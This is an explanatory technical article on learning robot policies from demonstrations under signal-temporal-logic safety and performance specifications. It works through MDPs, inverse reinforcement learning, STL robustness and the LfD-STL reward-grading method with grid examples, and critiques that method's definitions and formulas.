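# Learning policies from demonstrations under temporal-logic safety requirements and performance goals

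## Demonstrations, decision processes and temporal logic

Learning from demonstrations is a family of machine learning and robotics methods in which an agent learns behaviour from recorded examples of a task rather than from a hand-written program. For example, a person steers a robot arm, drives a car or clicks a path across a map, and a learning algorithm turns the recordings into a rule for acting. Temporal logic comes from software and hardware verification, where engineers use it to specify exactly what a system must do over time, such as always stay below a certain speed or eventually reach a destination. Researchers combine the two because recordings show how to carry out a task but don't state what must never happen. A formula can state such prohibitions exactly, though it leaves open how to move. Researchers disagree about where in the learning process to apply the formula and how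 much protection it gives there.

### Decision processes and two ways to learn from examples

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). As Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it, an MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution I over starting states, a transition distribution P(s′ | s, a), a reward function r, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a horizon, which is the number of steps and may be infinite. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the agent got there. A policy π gives, for each state, an action or a probability for each action. Running a policy produces a trajectory τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, sₖ), with probability

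p(τ) = I(s₀) × ∏ₜ P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) π(aₜ | sₜ).

The agent controls only the last factor. Its return is the discounted sum of rewards, Σₜ γᵗ rₜ. Reinforcement learning searches, usually by trial and error, for a policy with the highest expected return. A demonstration is a finite trajectory that someone else supplied.

An MDP assigns reward to single steps. A requirement such as "visit the charger before the door, and never the stairs" concerns the whole run, so rewards on single steps cannot express it unless the state also records the agent's progress toward meeting it. Much of the technical work on combining temporal-logic formulas with MDPs goes into adding this memory to the state.

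Behavioural cloning uses supervised learning to fit a policy that maps each recorded state to the demonstrator's action there. It needs neither a reward nor a model of the environment, and *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (Park and Levine, 2026) describes modern large-scale robot control as based mainly on cloning and imitation. The best-known weakness of cloning is compounding error, in which a small mistake takes the robot to a state slightly outside the recorded ones, where its next action is less reliable, and the mistakes accumulate. The standard correction, DAgger, runs the learned policy, has the expert supply the right action in the states the policy reached, adds these answers to the data and retrains (*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, 2026).

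Without such help, imitation errors can compound severely. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) constructed control problems in which the expert is smooth and deterministic and the system damps out disturbances by itself. They proved that any smooth, deterministic imitator makes an error on execution that is exponentially larger, in the number of steps, than its error on the expert's data. With discrete actions, the growth is at most polynomial. More complicated policies, such as those that commit to several actions at once, can avoid the exponential growth, and so can plain cloning if the demonstrations spread widely enough over the state space. Park and Levine hypothesise that human demonstrations are very narrowly distributed, so this condition may often fail in practice. They trained policies on an unlimited stream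 of narrowly distributed simulated demonstrations. On two tasks, policies that chose one action at a time failed almost completely despite the unlimited data, while policies that committed to 25 actions at a time did far better.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) first infers a reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour would be close to optimal, then derives a policy from it. The classical version assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, r(s, a) = θ · h(s, a), where h might record the distance covered or whether the robot is on grass, and θ holds the unknown weights. The expected return is then the sum of the features' expected discounted totals, weighted by θ. In feature matching, the learned policy reproduces the demonstrator's totals, so it earns the same expected return under the true weights, whatever they are. Feature matching does not identify a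 unique reward, since many choices of θ lead to policies with the same totals.

Maximum causal entropy IRL breaks the tie by taking, among the policies that match, the one whose choice of actions is most random. Causal entropy is the expected discounted sum of −log π(aₜ | sₜ), and the policy that maximises it satisfies

Q(s, a) = θ · h(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)],

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a),

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)).

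These are the equations of value iteration, the standard way to solve an MDP, with a smooth maximum over actions. The algorithm computes this policy for the current weights and compares its feature totals with the demonstrator's. It then raises the weight of each feature the demonstrator accumulated more of, lowers the weight of each one the demonstrator accumulated less of, and repeats. As long as the weights are finite, the policy gives every action a nonzero probability. The method can therefore treat a demonstrator's mistakes as noise, which is useful with human data, but the fitted policy never fully rules out an unsafe action.

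The word "causal" means that the entropy at each step is conditioned only on what the agent knows at that step. An earlier version maximised the entropy of whole trajectories. In a random environment, this adds what *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls "bonus entropy" for reaching states where the outcome is uncertain. Gleave and Toyer give the example of an agent that can take a long, sure path to its goal or a shortcut that sometimes ends in a bad state. The earlier version leads to risk-seeking behaviour in such cases, which makes it a poor default where safety matters.

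### What a demonstration leaves out

Neither method recovers a safety condition from the recordings alone. *Learning from Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic* (Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis, 2021) gives several reasons. A demonstration covers one starting configuration and one pattern of disturbances, so a policy inferred from it may act unsafely when either changes. Demonstrations also vary in quality with the demonstrator's skill, and there is no agreed measure for ranking them algorithmically. Even two faultless demonstrators may pursue different objectives, such as the shortest route or the smoothest.

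The most serious gap concerns avoidance. If a recorded path bends around an empty patch of floor, a learner cannot tell from the recording whether the patch hides a hole or the demonstrator just wandered. In IRL, this difficulty appears as ambiguity in the reward. Gleave and Toyer point out that reward functions consistent with the same demonstrations can lead to different optimal policies, and that the difference may lie only in states the demonstrations never visited. Because a careful demonstrator never visits the dangerous states, better demonstrations contain less direct evidence about what makes a state dangerous.

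Puranic's later dissertation, *Sample-efficient and robust neurosymbolic learning from demonstrations* (2024), accordingly uses specifications for "what to do" and demonstrations for "how to do it". This division explains why one would want a formal language alongside the demonstrations, though it is not perfectly clean, because his specifications are also partial and somebody has to write them correctly.

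### Temporal logic and robustness

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced for reasoning about programs in 1977, extends ordinary true-or-false logic with operators over time. Its atoms are simple facts about a state, such as "the robot is in the storage room". To "and", "or" and "not" it adds "next" (X), "always" or "globally" (G), "eventually" or "finally" (F), and "until" (U). Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, give the example of an office robot that must visit two offices again and again for ever, must never enter the conference room while it is busy, and must visit the break room at least once:

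G F office₁ ∧ G F office₂ ∧ G (busy ⇒ ¬conference) ∧ F break.

"G F" means that at every point in a run, there is another visit later. The formula is either true or false for a given run. It contains no clock times, and it does not distinguish between a run that stays far from unsafe states and one that barely avoids them.

Signal temporal logic (STL), introduced in 2004, adds both. Its atoms are inequalities f(x(t)) > 0 over a real-valued signal x, for example "the distance to the nearest wall, minus one metre, is positive", and each temporal operator has a time interval I. A formula is either an atom or built from smaller formulas using "not", "and", G_I, F_I or U_I; "or" and "implies" can be defined from these. Each formula has a truth value and a robustness ρ, a number that measures by how much the signal satisfies or violates the formula. In the table, t + I is the interval I counted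 from time t.

| Formula | Holds at time t when | Robustness at time t |
|---|---|---|
| f(x) > 0 | f(x(t)) is positive | f(x(t)) |
| ¬φ | φ fails at t | −ρ(φ, t) |
| φ ∧ ψ | both hold at t | the smaller of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
| φ ∨ ψ | at least one holds at t | the larger of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
| G_I φ | φ holds at every time in t + I | minimum of ρ(φ, t′) over t′ in t + I |
| F_I φ | φ holds at some time in t + I | maximum of ρ(φ, t′) over t′ in t + I |
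| φ U_I ψ | ψ holds at some t′ in t + I, and φ at every time from t until just before t′ | maximum, over t′ in t + I, of the smaller of ρ(ψ, t′) and the minimum of ρ(φ, t″) for t″ from t until just before t′ |

"Always" acts as an "and" over time, so its score is the lowest score at any moment, while "eventually" acts as an "or" and takes the highest. The scores are sound, meaning that a positive value implies that the signal satisfies the formula and a negative value implies that it violates the formula. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) restates the theorem that establishes this.

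A positive robustness value also gives a margin within which a run can change and still satisfy the formula. *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* (Fainekos and Pappas, 2009) uses a close relative of STL to require that a signal which drops below −10 rise above 10 within two time units. Two of the paper's signals satisfy this requirement, but a little added noise makes one of them fail. The paper defines a signal's true robustness as its distance from the nearest signal for which the formula has the opposite truth value, and proves that the minimum-and-maximum calculation never gives a magnitude larger than this distance. If the calculation gives a run a robustness of 0.5, every run that stays within 0.5 of it at all times also satisfies the formula. The guarantee holds for the distance measure in which the atoms are written, and the atoms of one task may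 have different units. In Puranic's example, a car's speed requirement can reach a robustness of 60 (miles per hour), but its steering requirement can reach only 1.6 (degrees). Speed would dominate a sum of the raw numbers, so he first maps each into a common range.

The calculation can be done by hand on a small grid. Suppose a robot starts at cell (0, 0) and aims for (4, 0), with one obstacle at (2, 0), and moves one cell at a time along rows and columns. Let d be the number of moves from the robot to the obstacle and g the number of moves to the goal. Puranic and colleagues use two formulas of this kind in their grid experiments, both covering the length of the run. G (d ≥ 1) means that the robot always avoids the obstacle, and F (g < 1) means that it eventually reaches the goal.

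The straight path passes through (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 0), (3, 0) and (4, 0), where d is 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2. Subtracting the threshold of 1 leaves 1, 0, −1, 0 and 1. The minimum is −1, at the one cell where the path hits the obstacle, and the other four cells do not offset it. For the goal, the margins 1 − g are −3, −2, −1, 0 and 1. The maximum is 1, so the path reaches its goal. The robustness of "avoid the obstacle and reach the goal" is the smaller of −1 and 1, which is −1. The robustness of "stay clear of the obstacle until the goal", (d ≥ 1) U (g < 1), is also −1, because the last cell gives the smaller of 1 and −1, and no earlier cell gives a higher value.

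The robot can instead go around the obstacle. A close detour steps up from (1, 0), crosses along the row above the obstacle and comes down to (3, 0), with d equal to 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2. A wide detour climbs two rows before crossing, with d equal to 2, 3, 4, 3, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2.

| Path | Moves | G (d ≥ 1) | F (g < 1) | F (g < 1) within 6 moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Close detour | 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
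| Wide detour | 8 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The close detour never enters the obstacle's cell, so it satisfies "d ≥ 1" at every step, yet it scores exactly 0. A run that stopped at (3, 0) would also score 0 on "g < 1" but would not satisfy it. A score of 0 therefore does not show whether a run satisfies a requirement, and how an algorithm treats a run can depend on whether it requires a score above zero or at least zero. The algorithm that Puranic and colleagues use to sort demonstrations into good and bad requires a robustness strictly above zero, so the close detour fails even though it avoids the obstacle. The last column shows that the wide detour is still two cells from the goal after six moves. No shorter route keeps the same margin from the obstacle, so with a six-move deadline the designer has to give up either the extra clearance or arriving on time.

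### Hard requirements and soft goals, safety and liveness

Puranic and colleagues divide specifications into hard requirements, which the designer would not trade away, and soft requirements, which the designer expects to trade off. Hard requirements must hold at all times and typically have the form G ψ. Their examples are a robot staying inside its workspace and joint velocities staying within a fixed range. Soft requirements concern performance and efficiency, such as reaching the goal in the fewest steps. They may compete with one another, and they count only once the hard requirements are met.

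An older division in computer science is between safety and liveness properties. Informally, a safety property requires that some bad thing never happens, and a liveness property requires that some good thing eventually does. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) gave an exact definition of liveness alongside a formal definition of safety. They treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states and a property P as a set of executions.

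- P is a safety property if every execution outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into P.
- P is a liveness property if every finite beginning, however unpromising, has some continuation that lies in P.

Every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "φ until ψ" means that φ must hold until ψ occurs (safety) and that ψ must eventually occur (liveness). To prove safety, one uses an invariant, a condition that every step preserves, whereas to prove liveness, one has to show that progress towards the required event cannot stall for ever.

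The division between hard and soft requirements differs from the division between safety and liveness, although the two coincide in simple examples. Safety and liveness differ in whether a finite stretch of behaviour can prove a violation. Designers choose which requirements of either kind are hard or soft, according to what they are willing to give up. "Eventually reach the goal", with no deadline, is a liveness property, and Puranic and colleagues class reaching the goal as soft in their grid experiments, subordinate to avoiding obstacles. A designer might well make it hard for a robot that delivers blood to an operating theatre. Puranic's dissertation allows for such cases, counting certain "bounded liveness" properties as hard, such as the requirement that a patrolling robot keep returning to a region. A safety property can also be soft. "Always keep a generous distance from the car in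 front" has the form G ψ and is a safety property, but any distance beyond the legal minimum is a matter of preference, on which Puranic's cautious and aggressive drivers differ.

"Reach the goal within six moves" is a safety property by Alpern and Schneider's definition, even though it sounds like liveness, because once six moves have passed without arrival, no continuation can satisfy it. Demonstrations are finite, so they can never violate a liveness property, since some continuation would always satisfy it. Scoring a recording against an "eventually" formula therefore imposes a deadline, even if that deadline is only the end of the recording.

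### Where a specification can enter learning

Designers can use the specification to grade the demonstrations and build a reward from the grades, as Puranic and colleagues do in their LfD-STL framework. They can impose it as a constraint, so that the trained policy must satisfy the formula or, in probabilistic versions of temporal logic, satisfy it with at least a stated probability. They can enforce it while the agent acts, using a component called a shield that replaces or forbids actions that could lead to a violation. Or they can learn the specification itself from demonstrations. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) does this by using the entropy principle behind IRL to infer a formula instead of a reward.

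## Using specifications to grade demonstrations and infer a reward

In LfD-STL, a designer writes a few STL specifications, a few people record demonstrations, and an algorithm scores every demonstration against every specification before any policy exists. The algorithm then turns the scores into a reward for each state, which a standard reinforcement learning method can use to train a policy. Puranic and colleagues presented the method in November 2020. Puranic's dissertation later corrected some of the definitions and explained more fully how the method handles random and continuous environments.

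### The case for grading

Puranic notes that deriving a policy directly from STL formulas takes a lot of computation. Demonstrations help by narrowing the search to routes that a person has already found workable. The formulas, in turn, provide a standard for judging the demonstrations, even if the designer specifies only the most important requirements, such as staying out of the holes.

The argument is most attractive when demonstrations are flawed. Nikolaidis told Dawson (2020), in *Showing Robots How to Drive a Car…In Just A Few Easy Lessons*, that standard methods either disregard an unsafe demonstration or learn the wrong thing from it. Methods that filter out bad recordings usually look for outliers, which works only if most of the recordings are good. If four drivers out of five cut across a forbidden corner, the careful driver is the outlier. A formula that forbids the corner marks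 all four runs as violations. It also locates the violation within each run, so the algorithm can penalise only that moment.

Grading also takes little computing time, which grows polynomially with the length of the formulas and recordings. The algorithm never has to solve an MDP while it infers the reward.

The dissertation assumes that at least one demonstration satisfies every specification, that the agent can observe the full state, and that the formulas accurately describe the task. The last assumption probably matters most. Puranic writes that if the formulas don't match the task, the agent will learn to satisfy them and miss the goal. The dissertation aims for a policy that meets every specification but checks this only empirically, and Puranic acknowledges in a footnote that the ideal procedure would involve verification.

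### One score per demonstration

Specifications rarely matter equally, so the designer arranges them in a directed acyclic graph, a diagram of arrows that never lead back to where they started. Each arrow runs from a specification to one that should yield to it. The ancestors of a specification φ are all those from which a path of arrows leads to φ. If Φ is the whole set, the weight of φ is

w(φ) = |Φ| − (number of ancestors of φ).

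The grid experiments rank the requirements in a simple chain, with avoiding obstacles first, reaching the goal second and getting there quickly third, so the weights are 3, 2 and 1. Puranic writes the time requirement as F (t ≤ T), where T is the length of the shortest route. Taken literally, this formula is satisfied by every run at its first step, when t is 0, so he presumably means a limit on the arrival time.

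A designer who forgets to connect a soft goal to the rest of the graph gives it as much weight as a hard requirement. In Puranic's example with five specifications, φ₁ precedes φ₂ and φ₃, φ₂ precedes φ₅, and φ₄ has no arrows. The weights of φ₁ through φ₅ are 5, 4, 4, 5 and 3, so the unconnected φ₄ ties with φ₁ for the highest. To avoid this, the graph typically has a path from every hard specification to every soft one. The user has to draw the graph, which Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis (2022) call a key limitation in *Learning Performance Graphs from Demonstrations via Task-Based Evaluations*. They address it by learning the graph from the demonstrations.

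The algorithm next passes the weights through a softmax, which makes them add up to 1:

w̃(φᵢ) = exp w(φᵢ) / Σⱼ exp w(φⱼ).

Each extra ancestor divides a specification's share by e, about 2.72. For the chain, the shares are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, whereas dividing 3, 2 and 1 by their sum would give 0.500, 0.333 and 0.167. The dissertation allows either method. *Signal Temporal Logic-Guided Apprenticeship Learning* (Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis, 2023) defends the exponential by citing earlier work on reward learning in which differences in performance follow an exponential form. This is more an analogy than a derivation, because the earlier work concerns variation between trajectories, while the softmax here acts on priorities between formulas.

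The score of a demonstration ξ is the weighted sum of its robustness values:

r = Σᵢ w̃(φᵢ) ρ(φᵢ, ξ).

Here ρ is the robustness after scaling to a common range, for example with the hyperbolic tangent (tanh). Tanh preserves signs, so scaling never turns a violation into a success. But it flattens large values, so violations of 3 and 10 units get almost the same score (−0.995 and −1.000).

Suppose two people each record a run of five states on a small grid. Both reach the goal in the same time, but one drives through an obstacle. The scaled scores below are made up for illustration.

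| Specification | Weight | After softmax | Good run | Bad run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the obstacle (hard) | 3 | 0.665 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Reach the goal (soft) | 2 | 0.245 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Arrive quickly (soft) | 1 | 0.090 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Weighted sum | | | 0.546 | −0.451 |

With linear weights, the good run would score 0.550, almost the same as with the softmax. The bad run would score −0.200, so the softmax more than doubles the penalty for the collision.

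### Good, bad and neither

The reward rule depends on whether a demonstration is good or bad. In the original paper, Puranic and colleagues call a demonstration good if it satisfies all the hard and soft specifications, even if it isn't optimal. They add that every state in a good demonstration satisfies every requirement. This makes sense for an "always" formula but not for "eventually reach the goal", because the states before the goal lack the required property. "Eventually" formulas can only be evaluated over the whole demonstration.

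Their definition of a bad demonstration, one that "does not satisfy any of the hard STL requirements", is ambiguous. It could mean that the demonstration fails all of them or at least one. The two readings differ when there is more than one hard requirement. In the dissertation's driving experiment, the car had to stay three units away from potholes and other obstacles and remain inside a workspace of 30 by 25 units. One driver clipped the pothole but stayed within the workspace, and another left the workspace but kept clear of the pothole. If "bad" meant failing every hard requirement, neither run would be bad.

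The mathematical condition in the original paper supports the stricter reading. Given a hard requirement G ψ, a demonstration is bad if ψ fails at some step. The dissertation corrects the wording to match, so that violating any one hard specification makes a demonstration bad. It labels both of these drivers' runs as bad.

Both versions assume that each violation happens at an identifiable step. This assumption works for invariants, but less well for the patrolling robot's hard requirement to keep returning to a region. If the robot stays away too long, no single position causes the violation, so a rule that penalises violating states has no obvious state to penalise.

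By these definitions, a run that avoids every obstacle but stops short of the goal isn't good, because it fails a soft specification, and isn't bad, because it passes all the hard ones. Such runs are common. For his 7 × 7 and 10 × 10 grids, Puranic used two good demonstrations, one bad and one he calls "incomplete". For the larger version of FrozenLake, a standard test in which an agent crosses a frozen lake with holes in it, he used four good demonstrations and one incomplete.

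The algorithm in the original paper treats an incomplete run as good because it only checks whether the robustness of every hard requirement is above zero. The driving experiment seems to do the same. Puranic counts six of the eight runs as good, but four of the eight were slow, so at least two slow runs were counted as good. If slow runs are those that fail the time requirement, these two belong by definition in the unlabelled middle group. The 2023 paper by Puranic and colleagues describes the method in yet another way, assigning rising rewards to demonstrations that satisfy the specification and negative rewards to states in demonstrations that violate "the task specifications". This wording does not limit penalties to hard requirements, so an incomplete run might be penalised.

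### From a score to state rewards

For a good demonstration with L states and score r, the state at step l receives

r(sₗ) = (l / L) × r.

In a bad demonstration, each state that violates a hard requirement receives the full negative score r, and every other state receives zero. States that appear in no demonstration also start at zero.

Suppose the grid in the example has its start at (0, 0), its goal at (2, 2) and an obstacle at (1, 1). The good run goes around the obstacle and the bad run goes through it.

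| Step | Good run | Reward | Bad run | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | 0.109 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | 0.219 | (1, 0) | 0 |
| 3 | (2, 0) | 0.328 | (1, 1), obstacle | −0.451 |
| 4 | (2, 1) | 0.437 | (1, 2) | 0 |
| 5 | (2, 2), goal | 0.546 | (2, 2), goal | 0 |

The asymmetry arises because one bad state is enough to violate an "always" requirement, so the algorithm can penalize that state alone. A good run has to get every step right, so the algorithm credits the whole path. The reward rises along the path so that the agent moves forward. If every state earned the same amount, the agent would have no reason to prefer the fourth cell to the second.

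Three of the bad run's five cells, including the start and the goal, also lie on the good run, so penalising the whole bad run would cancel much of the reward in those cells. Puranic and colleagues leave the other states at zero because those states may be part of another demonstration or of a policy that satisfies every specification.

The published rule gives less credit to bad demonstrations than Dawson's popular description suggests. Dawson writes that if a driver skips a stop sign but later brakes to avoid a crash, the robot would still learn from the braking. Under the published rule, if skipping the sign breaks a hard requirement, the braking is not penalized but gets zero reward. The robot learns to brake well only if a good demonstration shows it.

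The penalty also depends on how many states are in violation. A run that spent two steps inside an obstacle would receive −0.451 at each step, although robustness measures only the deepest violation, not how long it lasted. The rule works as intended only if a bad run's score is negative, which the weighted sum doesn't guarantee by itself.

Puranic and colleagues describe these rewards as non-Markovian because each one depends on an evaluation of the entire run. The reward for the third cell, for example, reflects whether the demonstrator later reached the goal. In a discrete environment, however, the algorithm outputs a table with one number per state, so an agent that trains on the table alone receives the same reward in a cell regardless of how it got there.

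Treating incomplete runs as good can cause problems at this stage. Suppose a run keeps well clear of the obstacle (a score of 0.5), stops in a dead end (−1) and ends within the time limit (0.2). Its weighted sum is about 0.106, so the algorithm assigns rewards that rise from 0.021 at the start to 0.106 in the dead end, which gives the agent a small incentive to go there. If the run passes closer to the obstacle, with a clearance score of 0.1, the sum becomes −0.160, and the algorithm penalizes every state on the path even though none violated a hard requirement. The sign changes at a clearance score of about 0.34. Whether the rewards encourage or discourage the agent from following an unfinished run therefore depends on how safe the run was, and they don't indicate what was wrong with it in either case.

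### Ranking and the combined reward

To combine the demonstrations, the algorithm sorts them by score and multiplies each one's state rewards by its rank. The best demonstration has the highest rank. It adds the results and normalises the total:

R(s) = Σⱼ rank(ξⱼ) × Rⱼ(s),

where Rⱼ(s) is the reward that demonstration ξⱼ gives to state s.

In the example, the bad run has rank 1 and the good run has rank 2. The good run's rewards double, so the goal's reward becomes 1.093, while the obstacle's stays at −0.451. If the algorithm normalises rewards by the largest magnitude, the five cells on the good path have rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and the obstacle has a reward of −0.413. The cell (1, 2), which only the bad run visited, has a reward of 0.

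The balance between rewards and penalties varies with the scaling. In one of Puranic's experiments on a 5 × 5 grid, also with one good and one bad demonstration, the penalty for hitting the obstacle was so large that the safe cells and the goal looked almost alike in the plot of the reward.

Multiplying by rank strengthens good demonstrations, as intended, but it can penalise a mildly bad run more than a worse one. The worst run always has rank 1, so its penalty is never enlarged. If two bad runs score −0.9 and −0.5, their ranks are 1 and 2, and the violating states receive −0.9 and −1.0. Extra good demonstrations also dilute the penalties. If three more people record nearly the same good route, the good runs have ranks 2, 3, 4 and 5, totalling 14. The goal's reward is then about 7.65, and normalisation reduces the obstacle's penalty to about −0.06, which makes the recorded collision look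 almost harmless. Ranking the bad runs separately and giving the worst the highest rank would remove the reversal, but the dilution would remain unless the algorithm also normalised the penalties separately.

If one demonstration scores at least as high as another on every specification, its weighted sum is also at least as high, because the weights are never negative. Puranic and colleagues prove that this still holds when the algorithm learns the graph. The result does not cover pairs in which one run is safer and the other is faster. Their ranking depends on the weights. According to the dissertation, a bad demonstration may sometimes rank above a good one, and the method relies on later training to correct for this.

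### Environments with chance

The original rule ignores the possibility that an action might go wrong. Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis, in *Learning From Demonstrations Using Signal Temporal Logic in Stochastic and Continuous Domains*, extended the method, and Puranic gives the derivation in the dissertation. Suppose that the robot makes its chosen move with probability 1 − p and otherwise makes one of the other moves at random. If it repeats the demonstrator's actions, it will reproduce the whole run only some of the time. The extension compensates by choosing a larger score r̂, so that r̂ times the probability of following the run to the end equals the original score:

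r̂ = r / ∏ₗ P(sₗ₊₁ | sₗ, aₗ) = r / (1 − p)^(L − 1),

where the product runs over the L − 1 moves. The reward of each state then becomes

- (1 − p) × (l / L) × r̂ for the state at step l of a good demonstration;
- (1 − p) × r̂ for a violating state of a bad demonstration.

The algorithm also gives some of this reward to neighbouring states. If the robot could have slipped into a different cell at some step, that cell receives the reward of the intended one, multiplied by the probability of the slip. Since this probability is less than 1, neighbours of good states get smaller rewards and neighbours of violating states get smaller penalties than the states themselves. Puranic describes good demonstrations as attractors and bad ones as repellers.

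The dissertation's formula for the slip probability appears to contain a counting error. It defines N as the number of actions other than the chosen one, then gives each of them probability p / (N − 1). With four moves and p = 0.2, N is 3, and the probabilities of all four moves add up to 1.1. With only two moves, the formula divides by zero. The probabilities add up to 1 if N counts all the actions, which in the four-move case gives each wrong move probability 0.2 / 3, or about 0.067.

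With this correction and p = 0.2, the chance of following a five-state run to its end is 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. The good run's score rises from 0.546 to 1.334, and the bad run's falls from −0.451 to −1.102. Before ranking, the goal is worth 1.067 and the obstacle −0.882.

The spillover also creates errors. The good run passes beside the obstacle twice, at (1, 0) and at (2, 1), and a slip at either cell could land the robot in it. The good run therefore gives the obstacle positive rewards of 0.043 and 0.071, which would make it slightly attractive if there were no other demonstration. Adding the bad run's contribution, with both runs weighted by their ranks, brings the obstacle's value to about −0.65. The bad run also lowers the value of the safe cell at (2, 0) by 0.059, but the good run contributes 1.281 there. Puranic acknowledges such discrepancies and relies on checks of the hard requirements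 during training to correct them. He adds that more demonstrations would also help.

Dividing by the probability of the whole run favours long demonstrations. At p = 0.2, the multiplier is about 2.4 for a run of five states and about 69 for a run of twenty. Two equally good demonstrations can differ by a factor of 28 in reward just because one is longer. In his experiments Puranic capped the maximum reward for practical reasons, which limits the effect. The multiplier is probably also larger than it needs to be. A trained policy can choose a new action after a slip, so its chance of finishing the task is higher than its chance of reproducing one exact sequence of states. The human demonstrators in the grid experiments also had to adapt after slips. They sometimes clicked on one cell and landed in another without knowing why, then carried on from there until they reached the goal or gave up.

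Unlike the original method, the extension needs transition probabilities. Puranic suggests two ways to estimate them. The system could ask the user whether each state or segment of a demonstration was as desired and use the share of negative answers, or an agent could try to follow the demonstration and count how often it strays. The second estimate is closer to what the formula requires, because a user may dislike a segment for reasons unrelated to slipping.

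### Continuous states

In a continuous environment, an agent will almost never return to exactly the same state as a demonstrator, so a table of rewards for visited states is nearly useless. The dissertation therefore places a Gaussian distribution around each recorded state, draws a fixed number of sample points, and treats them as states the agent might have reached instead. It estimates each point's probability under the distribution from the point's distance to the centre, and uses this in place of the transition probability in the reward rule. The algorithm then scales the rewards by rank and uses regression to fit a function, such as a neural network or a Gaussian process, to the resulting dataset of states and rewards. This function can predict a reward for any state.

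The cloud is a crude model of motion because it has the same width in every direction, whereas a car at speed is much more likely to end up ahead of its intended position than beside it. It describes noise in the recorded position better than it describes how the vehicle can move.

Puranic tested the procedure on the driving task, using eight runs that users recorded with a steering wheel or a keyboard. He drew 20 samples around each state, with a standard deviation of 0.03 in the low-noise case. Most of the map still had a reward of zero, so he trained a neural network with two hidden layers to fill the gaps. The predicted rewards closely matched the boundaries, the hazards and the goal. However, the network's inputs included a label that marked each position as an obstacle, the goal, outside the workspace or ordinary road. He assumed that a perception system would supply these labels. With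 them, the network could assign low rewards to obstacles without learning their locations from the demonstrations, so the close match is weak evidence that regression alone can recover hazards. A smooth function might also blur a narrow hazard into the safe ground around it, because the fitting procedure minimises average error and does not require violating states to keep a negative reward.

### Repairing a bad demonstration

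LfD-STL uses only the violating states of a bad demonstration and ignores the rest of the run. In *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations via Temporal Behavior Tree-Guided Trajectory Repair*, Puranic, Baras and colleagues (2026) try to recover the rest by correcting the run before learning. They write the task as a temporal behaviour tree with STL formulas at its leaves. Its other nodes can put subtasks in order, require at least a given number of them, or accept any one of them. For each violating run, an optimiser searches for the closest run of the same length that satisfies the tree and follows a linear model of the robot's motion. Closeness is the sum of the distances between corresponding states.

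On the small grid, the repaired version of the bad run can go around either side of the obstacle, with a total deviation of four cells. One of these two repairs is the good run from the example. In general, finding the best repair is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently, so Puranic and colleagues use a greedy shortcut where possible. When the tree leaves a choice open, such as which goal to visit or when, they fix the option with the highest robustness and solve the much easier problem that remains. If that problem has no solution, they try other options until they reach a time limit.

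The repaired runs then guide the agent through two functions of its position. One is highest on a repaired path and falls off exponentially with distance from it. The other is zero within a chosen distance of the path and −1 beyond that. At each step, the agent receives a reward based on how well it satisfies the tree, plus the discounted weighted sum of the two functions at its new position minus their weighted sum at its old one. This addition, called potential-based shaping, doesn't change which policies are optimal. The demonstrations can help the agent find a good policy faster, but the formal specification determines what counts as good. In LfD-STL, the graded demonstrations supply most of the reward, so a poor set can change which policy is best.

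Repair also has drawbacks. The repaired dataset no longer shows where the demonstrator went wrong, so the agent has to learn about the obstacle from the specification. The distance penalty also applies everywhere far from a repaired path, so it doesn't distinguish a safe corridor that nobody used from a hole. Puranic and colleagues present the guidance as independent of how a particular robot moves. This is true of the two functions, which use only positions, but the repair step needs an approximate model of the robot's motion. The original LfD-STL method could grade and penalise a bad demonstration without one.

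## Training on the graded reward and learning which goals take priority

Once grading has given every state a reward, Puranic and colleagues train the agent with Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method. They change two of its steps so that the hard requirements also apply during training. In later papers they replace the hand-drawn priority graph with a learned one, and then use the agent's own runs to revise the reward.

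### Checking the path so far

Q-learning keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for each state and action. The entry estimates the discounted reward that the agent will collect if it takes action a in state s and acts well afterwards. After each move to a new state s′, the algorithm shifts the entry towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. Puranic and colleagues add a term b to the reward:

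Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + b + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

Here r is the graded reward, α is the learning rate, and b is the sum of the robustness values for all the hard requirements, computed on the path so far. The episode ends when the agent reaches the goal or any of these robustness values falls below zero. On the grids, Puranic and colleagues set γ to 0.99 and α to 0.1, had the agent explore at random with probability 0.4, and trained for 3,000 to 10,000 episodes.

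For an "always" requirement, the robustness of the path so far is the smallest margin yet, so it can only stay the same or fall. In the earlier grid, the start is at (0, 0), the obstacle at (2, 0) and the goal at (4, 0). The close detour passes beside the obstacle on its first move, and b is then 0 for the rest of the run, however far away the robot moves. On the wide detour, b is 1 at every move. The same move from the same cell can therefore earn different rewards depending on where the robot has been, but the Q-table records only the current cell, so it keeps one value for all these histories. A designer could fix this by adding the smallest margin so far to the state.

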